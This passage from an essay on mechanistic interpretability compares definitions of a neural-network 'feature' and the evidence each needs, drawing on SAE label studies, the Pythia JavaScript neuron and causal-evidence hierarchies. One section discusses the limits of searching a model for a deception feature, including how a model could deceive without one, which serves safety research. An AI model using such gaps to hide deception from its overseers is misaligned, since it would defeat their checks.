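But the test can be too easy to pass. Suppose the researcher applies it to the raw input and treats the direction (1, 1, 0) as carrying S. Moving the base input (1, 2, 3) along this direction until x + y equals 9 gives (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12, as the simpler model predicts. So S passes the test at the input, before the network has computed anything. Passing shows that the output depends on x and y through their sum, but not that some layer has already added them.

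For similar reasons, the test doesn't exclude cat + car. If the network treats the strengths of cat and car linearly, a model with the variables s = cat + car and d = cat − car makes the same predictions as one with separate variables for cat and car, because it can recover cat as (s + d)/2 and car as (s − d)/2. The test also allows "is training image 4,187" as a variable if the network treats that memorised image as a special case. The mathematics doesn't require human concepts, but someone has to write down the simpler model before testing it, and a researcher can't propose a variable that nobody has thought of.

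### A part that cannot be split

Other definitions try to identify the right pieces without starting from a property. Engels and colleagues first define a feature very broadly, as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. A one-dimensional feature assigns one number, and a two-dimensional feature assigns two. They then ask which features are irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split its coordinates into two groups,

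Rf + c = (a, b),

so that the distribution of a and b over the inputs meets at least one of two conditions:

- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), which means that a and b are statistically independent.
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1, δ(b) fixes b at zero, and the two terms describe distributions that do not overlap.

Latitude and longitude could be a separable feature, if one coordinate of a place gave no information about the other. A code with a separate axis for each breed of dog is a mixture, because only one axis is active at a time. The days of the week on a circle are neither separable nor a mixture in any useful sense, because the first coordinate alone narrows the day down to one or two.

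Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly. The formula for mixtures is also too permissive for seven exact points, because a line through any two of them separates a lower-dimensional part from the rest. Engels and colleagues therefore defined two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and is zero if the feature is separable. For seven equally likely days at exact positions, it would be about 1.95 bits. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that lie within a narrow band around some line. For the same seven days, it would be 2/7, because no such band contains more than two points.

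They computed both measures for 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2. Ranked by irreducibility, the days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. So the criterion can find structure in a model without starting from a list of concepts. But they acknowledge that its graded form may be subjective and that it is purely statistical, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the structure it finds.

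The criterion also excludes fewer mixtures of concepts than its name suggests. It correctly splits the plane that contains cat and car into those two features, rather than their sum and difference, if cat and car are independent and not normally distributed. The sum and difference are then dependent. For example, if cat and car are each either 0 or 1, a sum of 2 implies a difference of 0. But cat + car, when proposed as a feature on its own, counts as irreducible because it has only one dimension. So does a one-dimensional feature that is active on a single memorised example.

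Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, generalise the idea. They define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. This excludes cat + car if cat and car are such factors. Their definition also covers abstract concepts that are not patterns in the input. Like Elhage and colleagues, they reject definitions based on human concepts. Their example is adversarial inputs, in which changes too small for a person to notice cause a network to make errors, perhaps because it relies on patterns that people do not recognise.

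Under the general version, it is hard to know when to stop dividing a feature. "Dog" is a mixture of breeds that never occur together, and each breed can be divided further, until only individual pictures are left. Bereska and Gavves avoid this by counting only components that the model represents. But then a researcher has to know which components the model represents before deciding whether "dog" is a feature, and that was the original question. Components are also rarely independent in practice. Fur and ears usually occur together, and a picture that shows a cat is less likely to show a car.

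### The shortest adequate description

A feature can also be defined by description length. Suppose someone wants to record a model's activations on a large sample of text as briefly as possible, with an error below a fixed limit. They can write down a dictionary of directions once, then describe each activation vector by listing the directions it uses and their strengths. The features are the directions in whichever dictionary makes the total length, including the dictionary itself, as short as possible. This limits the size of the dictionary, because adding a direction reduces the total only if it shortens the descriptions by more than the length of its own entry.

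Features can also be defined as the dictionary of directions that minimises the combined length of the dictionary and the descriptions written with it. This corrects the tendency of sparse autoencoders to learn latents that combine several properties. With ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common and independent, a dictionary can have 20 separate directions or 100 for the combinations. Naming a colour and a shape separately takes log₂ 10 + log₂ 10, or about 6.6 bits, the same as naming one of 100 combinations, but the dictionary with 20 directions is a fifth as long. If cats and cars seldom appear together, the criterion also rules out replacing their two directions with the sum and difference, because a picture of a cat would then need two directions instead of one.

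Giving a memorised example its own direction is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. Suppose that a typical activation vector uses 20 directions from a dictionary of about a million. Each direction takes 20 bits to name, plus 8 bits for its strength, so the vector takes 560 bits. With its own direction, the vector would take only 28 bits, saving 532 each time it occurs. But a new direction with 1,000 coordinates of 8 bits each adds 8,000 bits to the dictionary, so it reduces the total only if the vector occurs at least 16 times.

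By the same calculation, if someone doubles the sample of text, a vector that occurred eight times will occur about 16 times and be included in the dictionary. This is a problem because the size of the sample then affects what counts as a feature, much as model size does under the large-model definition.

The result also depends on the language of the description. If an element can be a plane, the seven days of the week need only two directions and a short list of angles, but they need several directions if every element has to be a single direction with a positive strength. The error limit matters too, since a loose one removes rare features. Researchers have no practical way to find the shortest description for a large model, so they can only compare the candidates they have. Finally, a short description may capture regularities of the text that the model never uses, because the criterion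 covers only the activations and not what later layers do with them.

### A component of the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies the idea of description length to the weights instead of the activations. Its method is attribution-based parameter decomposition. Let θ be the list of all the weights in a network. The method writes it as a sum of lists of the same size,

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ,

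and calls each of them a parameter component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which develops the method further, says that the components are the network's mechanisms if they satisfy three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
- **Simplicity:** each component is as simple as possible. In practice, training favours matrices of low rank, which transform only a few directions.

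This is a definition of a mechanism, but one can also see it as an alternative to activation features, and it handles the cat and car example well. Suppose one layer copies the strengths of cat and car to the next, so its weights are the identity matrix. One can divide this matrix into a component that copies cat and a component that copies car, or into one that copies the sum and one that copies the difference:

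[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1],

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

Here a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Both versions are faithful, and all four components have rank one. For a picture of only a cat, with activations (1, 0), the component that copies cat gives the correct output by itself. In the other version, the components give (½, ½) and (½, −½), so the network needs both. Minimality therefore favours separate components for cat and car. If cat and car always appeared together at equal strength, minimality would favour the component that copies their sum, because it would always give the correct output by itself.

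*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for studying weights. Methods based on activations have not produced a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms, because latents can split and the arrangement of their directions often remains unexplained. Gradient descent changes a network by changing its weights, so it is natural to look for the mechanisms there.

According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, some earlier attempts to interpret weights assumed that individual weights were meaningful, while others used standard factorisations such as the singular value decomposition. This decomposition can reveal interpretable structure, but it works on one layer at a time and cannot identify mechanisms in superposition.

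Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates how much each component matters for an input, keeps the k most important ones, and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. Every component is as large as the whole model, so 1,000 components for a model with a billion weights would require a trillion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-one matrices instead. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each one takes 8,192 numbers rather than 16.8 million. The method also learns a function that estimates which rank-one matrices matter for each input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose k.

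*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds on these methods. It allows more blocks than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can find mechanisms that act on features in superposition, and then clusters the blocks into full components. Circular features require this clustering. For example, the operation "two days later" is a rotation of a plane, which takes a matrix of rank two. There are infinitely many ways to split that matrix into two blocks of rank one, so any particular split is arbitrary.

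The main difficulty is that a component of the weights is an operation the network performs rather than a property it represents. The component that copies cat has an input direction and an output direction, and one could call either the cat feature. But if ten mechanisms use the cat direction, the decomposition contains ten components, and someone still has to notice that they involve the same property. The conditions also don't exclude memorised examples. If a network has stored one image in its weights, a component it needs only for that image satisfies minimality very well. Including such components may be an advantage in a complete account of the network, but the result is not a list of general concepts.

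Some methods divide the weights themselves into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for directions in weight space, but by reconstructing gradients for individual examples. The two approaches could find different components in the same network.

### Which definitions fit with the large-model one

The large-model definition does not provide a way to find a feature in the model under study, but several of these definitions can. Larger networks would determine which properties are features, and a direction that predicts and affects one of these properties would show where the smaller model represents it. Directions conflict with the large-model definition only if every direction that varies with a property counts as a feature, because cat + car would then count as one.

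Causal abstraction combines more closely with the large-model definition. If a small network simulates a larger one, the larger network can serve as the simpler causal model, with a variable for each of its neurons. Researchers could match each dedicated neuron in the larger network to a direction in the small one, then swap values between inputs and check whether the two networks respond alike. This would test the simulation hypothesis directly and reveal cases in which the small network computes with something else, such as midpoints.

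Defining features by a large network's weights could give the same list as defining them by its neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer has its own incoming and outgoing weights. If a neuron is dedicated to cats, its weights matter only when a cat is present, so they form a natural rank-one component. In smaller networks, where features share neurons, the two definitions give different lists.

The irreducibility definition and the large-model definition both count independent properties that vary along a single dimension as features. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under certain conditions, training assigns each such property its own neuron. A circle is irreducible but has no single neuron, so it is a feature only under the irreducibility definition.

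Defining a feature by its usefulness to a network conflicts with the large-model definition whenever a small network relies on a quantity that larger networks no longer use. Adjusting thresholds cannot resolve the conflict, because the large-model definition depends on what other networks do rather than on what is useful to the small one.

Defining features by the shortest description excludes rare features that the large-model definition might include. For example, the dictionary will not have an entry for a person whose name occurs twice in the sample, although a large enough network might have a neuron for that person.

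The table compares the definitions as their proponents state them. "No" in the first column means that the definition alone does not exclude cat + car. The last column is about testing a proposed feature in a present-day model.

| Definition | Excludes cat + car? | Admits concepts unknown to humans? | Admits circular features? | Excludes memorised examples? | Applies to the model at hand? | Permits a test today? |
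|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-model definition | Yes, if large networks separate them | Yes | No | Mostly | Only through larger models | Only if a model has the neuron |
| Direction that varies with a property | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irreducible feature (Engels and colleagues) | No, if proposed alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by degree |
| Irreducible unit (Bereska and Gavves) | Yes, if cat and car are independent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No agreed test |
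| Structure that predicts and affects a concept | Depends on "distinct" | Yes, on the formal definition | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with labelled examples |
| Data useful for later computation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Variable in a causal abstraction | No | In principle | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once someone proposes the variable |
| Element of the shortest description | Yes, if they seldom co-occur | Yes | If elements can be planes | Unless repeated often | Yes | Only by comparing candidates |
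| Component of the weights | Yes, if they occur separately | Yes | Yes, as rank-two components | No | Yes | Yes, at limited scale |

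## What each definition lets a study claim

The large-model definition determines which properties are features, but not which of them a given model has. To claim that a model has a feature for JavaScript, a study must therefore show that sufficiently large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to JavaScript, and that the model itself represents JavaScript in some form, perhaps only as a direction spread over many neurons. If any direction that varies with a property counts as a feature, the study needs only a linear probe that recognises JavaScript in new examples.

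The definition also changes what evidence other common claims need. The table lists that evidence for five claims about a model M and a property X, under four definitions.

| Claim | Large-model definition | Latent in a large SAE | Direction that varies with a property | Structure that predicts and affects a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M has a feature for X | Large networks reliably have a neuron for X, and M represents X | Large SAEs trained on M reliably have a latent for X | A linear probe finds X in new examples | A probe finds X, and changing what it reads changes the output |
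| M has n features | A complete list from larger networks, checked against M | A reason to prefer one dictionary size | None, because there are infinitely many | A complete list of concepts |
| M has no feature for X | No large network reliably has a neuron for X, or M does not represent X | No latent for X at any large dictionary size | No direction varies with X | Nothing that predicts X also affects the output |
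| Two models share a feature for X | The evidence in the first row, for both models | Matching latents | Probes for X work in both | Probes and interventions work in both |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour | A separate intervention | A separate intervention | A separate intervention | True by definition |

A study should not report part of its definition as a discovery. If it defines features as structures that affect the output, it cannot discover that features affect the output, because the definition already excludes anything that doesn't. Likewise, under the large-model definition every feature recurs across large networks, so "features are universal" is not a finding. A study could instead find that many neurons recur, because neurons are not defined by recurrence.

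### A neuron for JavaScript

The JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B is among the best-documented candidates for a feature. It has a match in an OPT model, and it picked out nearly all the JavaScript in a collection of code. This evidence supports some claims better than others.

If a feature is a property that humans can understand, there is a strong case that the neuron represents one, because programmers recognise JavaScript and Dravid and colleagues checked the neuron's selections against the true labels.

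The case under the large-model definition is weaker. The match is evidence that the neuron appears reliably in models of roughly one size, but not in larger ones. Larger models might replace it with several neurons that respond to different uses of JavaScript, in which case JavaScript would not be a feature under the threshold reading. The collection also contained only code, so we can't tell whether the neuron is dedicated to JavaScript.

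The test provides no evidence that Pythia uses the neuron, because the result would be the same if the neuron had no effect on Pythia's output. Dravid and colleagues used the neuron's activations only to choose training data for a different model, GPT-2. GPT-2 improved because it trained on JavaScript, and it improved just as much when the researchers chose the code by its labels instead.

A causal test would set the neuron to zero in Pythia and compare the effect on JavaScript with the effect on other text. But a small effect would be hard to interpret, as with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model, because other neurons may carry the same information.

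### A coffee latent that is active on coffins

For SAE latents, the evidence that a model has a feature for X often includes a label written by another language model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 published SAEs, one per layer, each with 32,768 latents. The language model o4-mini had written each label after seeing text on which the latent was active.

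Some labels were accurate. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. Ronge and colleagues also steered the model by raising or lowering the latent's activation while it generated text. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but continued it with coffee when they raised the latent's activation.

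A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, and Llama continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the latent, the model wrote about a casket instead. Another latent, with a label about exposure to hazards, was also active on exposure in photography. A third, whose label mentioned climate change, was active on almost 97 percent of tokens.

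Ronge and colleagues conclude that the "coff" latent undermines the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, since the aim was to find human concepts and not sequences of characters. This follows only if features have to be human concepts. The presence of the token "coff" is a property of the input, and large networks might reliably have a neuron for it. The latent also meets the stricter requirement of predicting and affecting something, because it is active on the token and suppressing the latent keeps the model from writing the token. So the experiment is good evidence that the label is wrong, but it is also fairly good evidence that the latent corresponds to a feature.

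Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand because, they say, they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the study cannot show how common such errors are. But a few clear failures are enough to show that a label alone does not establish what a latent tracks.

### How many coffee features

The 32 SAEs have about a million latents, and more than 150 of them have labels that mention coffee. Neither number is a count of Llama's features. The SAEs' makers chose to have eight latents for every dimension of the residual stream, and if they had chosen sixteen, there would be about two million latents. Each layer also has its own SAE, so a property that stays in the residual stream from one layer to the next can have a latent in every layer.

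Restricting the count to one layer doesn't settle it. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for café culture, and compared the rescaled activations of all five latents. The latent with the matching label scored highest on only two of the five lists.

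Layer 18 has five coffee features if every latent is a feature, but only one if features are properties of the input and all five latents track coffee. Under the large-model definition, the number depends on how many coffee-related properties have their own neurons in larger networks, which nobody has checked.

Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty in 2022. They noted that one can count features in a model without superposition by counting neurons, but that anyone looking for feature directions in an ordinary model also has to decide how many to look for. They thought a dictionary might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. A study can avoid the problem by counting something with an explicit rule, as Dravid and colleagues do with matched neurons.

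### Claims of absence

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in large part because they hoped to be able to prove that something is absent from a model. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing the model on examples can't provide this confidence, because the model might behave differently on other inputs. With a complete list of the model's features, researchers could make statements about all of them and so rule out certain kinds of circuit. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues regard making such a list as equivalent to removing superposition, because the list is what researchers would need to unfold a model into a larger network without superposition.

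In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues add that finding no "deceptive behavior" feature "isn't quite what we want", because they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story or recognise a scam, so a feature for it doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. They suggest that researchers might instead show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. This is closer to what a safety claim needs, but it still requires a complete list of such features because it covers all of them.

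A model might also deceive people without a feature for deception, by combining a feature for what the user believes with one for what the user wants to hear. If large networks always worked this way, deception would not be a feature under the large-model definition, and a correct report that the model has no deception feature would not be reassuring. A search for deception also depends on what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers still have to clarify what deceiving and lying are, and whether current models have the mental states needed to do either.

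SAEs provide long lists, but not complete ones. Suppose a researcher reads the labels of all 34 million latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and finds none for deception. To conclude that Sonnet does not represent deception, the researcher would have to assume all of the following:

1. **The dictionary is large enough.** This SAE lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that Sonnet could list.
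2. **The dictionary covers the activations.** The SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a feature could be hidden there.
3. **The labels are right.** If 99.9 percent of them were accurate, 34,000 would still be wrong.
4. **No combination of latents represents deception.** Two broader latents can together identify New York City, and something similar may be true of deception.

No single dictionary can justify the first assumption, because the next larger one may contain a latent it lacks. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because a larger SAE also has narrower latents, more labels to check and more latents that are active too rarely to interpret.

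The list would also have to hold for inputs unlike those in the sample. Elhage and colleagues make this point about a related shortcut. In their toy models, features that often occur together tend to have orthogonal directions, so one could try to understand a model separately on each narrow kind of input. They reject this as a basis for safety claims, which must cover the whole range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

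Searches that don't use SAEs have similar limits. Failing to find a dedicated neuron is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a property. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that was individually selective for a task's variables and could still decode those variables from the remaining population. A failed linear probe isn't conclusive either, as the search for disc colours in the Othello model showed.

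More limited claims of absence are easier to support. A researcher can report that no linear probe trained on a given set of examples could detect X in a given layer, or that no latent in a particular SAE was active on more than a few of 1,000 deceptive answers. Such results are useful for comparing models, but they apply only to the method and sample used. To conclude that the model has no feature for X, the researcher also has to argue that the method would have found one if it existed.

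### Features shared between models

Labels are poor evidence that two models share a feature. Ronge and colleagues found three latents in Llama with the same label, "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. The latents activated differently on a text about coffee and had different effects when used for steering. If the same label can describe three different latents in one model, a shared label cannot establish that latents in two models are the same.

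Comparing activations on the same inputs is better, but a match between neurons shows only that they respond alike. The two models could still use that information differently, just as two networks can add numbers on a circle by different methods. A missing match shows even less. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating matched neurons as a complete map of what models share, since some shared computation may occur in circuits, attention heads or subspaces that correspond to no single neuron.

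Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they tested Llama and assumed a weak form of universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about Llama's SAEs than about Anthropic's, which were trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and had up to a thousand times as many latents in a single layer.

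### What an intervention establishes

To show that a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain which claims such an experiment can support. Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests. Let h be the activations of a layer and y be whether the model refuses.

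- **Association:** h predicts refusal, so p(y | h) differs from p(y). This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer.
- **Intervention:** setting the activations to some value h′ changes how often the model refuses, so p(y | do(h = h′)) differs from p(y). This supports a claim about the effect of that change under the tested conditions.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change to h would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that prompt only.

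Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language and affect both h and whether the model refuses. Then h would predict refusal, but changing h might not affect it.

Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for a neural network than for a patient, who cannot both take and not take the same drug on the same day, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The researcher must still decide what else to hold fixed, such as whether later layers may respond to the change, and different choices can give different answers. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual guarantees ideal but exceptionally difficult to obtain.

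Steering shows that a direction can be used to control the model, but not that the model uses that direction to represent a concept. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the added activation may be unlike anything that occurs in normal use. If a feature is defined as a structure that predicts and affects a concept, the direction could still qualify. If a feature is defined as a variable in a causal model, the study needs further evidence, for instance that changing the direction together with other variables has the expected combined effect.

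The strength of the intervention matters too. When Ronge and colleagues raised a latent for tennis by a coefficient of 1, Llama's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. At 2, it was tennis. With a latent for the effects of coffee on health, Llama's stated favourite drink was coffee at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar began to break down at 8. Changing the feature changed behaviour at every one of these settings, but the change matched the label at only some of them.

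Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. For each claim, they compared the level of evidence the method provides with the level the wording suggests. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This pilot study's result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they say can imply a counterfactual claim, although an author may mean only that a probe can decode something. They therefore call these gaps potential and attribute them to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

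Hu and colleagues add a distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is relevant if changing it alters the behaviour, but this may not show what the component does. In their example from zebra finches, suddenly silencing a song region of the brain disrupts singing, yet birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change also disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself contributes. Language models have the opposite problem, because later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, which makes the measured effect too small.

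Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting what should and should not change. The JavaScript neuron might make JavaScript keywords more likely or the syntax of other languages less likely. Setting it to zero would make Pythia worse at predicting JavaScript in both cases, so they could be told apart only by checking which tokens became more or less likely.

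### Working without a definition

Researchers have kept learning about neural networks while disagreeing about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to commit to a definition too early, and they cite *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos in support. Lakatos describes a class discussing the theorem that a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. The students have to decide whether the theorem is false or the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, and arguing about it helps them understand both the theorem and the concept of a polyhedron.

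The dog neuron that splits into breeds and the circle of days could serve as counterexamples, as the hollow cube does in Lakatos's book. But the students in the book can learn from a counterexample only because someone has stated a definition to test against it. The book is therefore a poor argument for leaving definitions unstated, though it is a good one for revising them.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and a firing neuron is a simple component at one level and a complicated mechanism of ion channels at another. They argue that feature splitting seems like a failure only if one expects a single true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention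 for a particular purpose.

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to make this precise. Suppose one researcher describes a layer by the strengths of cat and car, and another by their sum and difference. A linear classifier can detect cats equally well from either description. The first is better for changing only what the model represents about cats, because changing the sum alone affects both cats and cars. Steering is an intermediate case, since it may only require identifying the group of dimensions that belongs to a concept, without separating every dimension within it.

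Some researchers would judge units by their usefulness alone. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues that researchers choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge progress by results on those tasks instead of by measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this pragmatic approach from the ambitious one, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Ronge and colleagues reach a similar position from their experiments with coffee latents. They compare AI safety with medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on careful trials even if nobody knows how the drugs affect every molecular pathway.

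Joshi and colleagues object that success on a task matters only if it carries over to other situations, which depends on whether the method has found something the model uses. They cite evidence that probes built on SAE latents can fail when the data change. The comparison with medicine has the same weakness, because a drug trial can recruit people like those who will take the drug, while a developer worried about deception is partly worried about situations no test has covered.

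Still, much useful work needs no definition of a feature. A study can claim that raising a certain latent made Llama write about coffee, that a probe detects refusals, or that a neuron detects JavaScript, and each claim is exact and testable without the word "feature". A study needs a definition when it makes a claim about all features, such as how many a model has, whether most of them recur in other models, or whether any of them represents deception. Without one, researchers can find better monitors and better ways to control models, but they have to give up the 2022 hope of proving a model safe by going through everything it represents.
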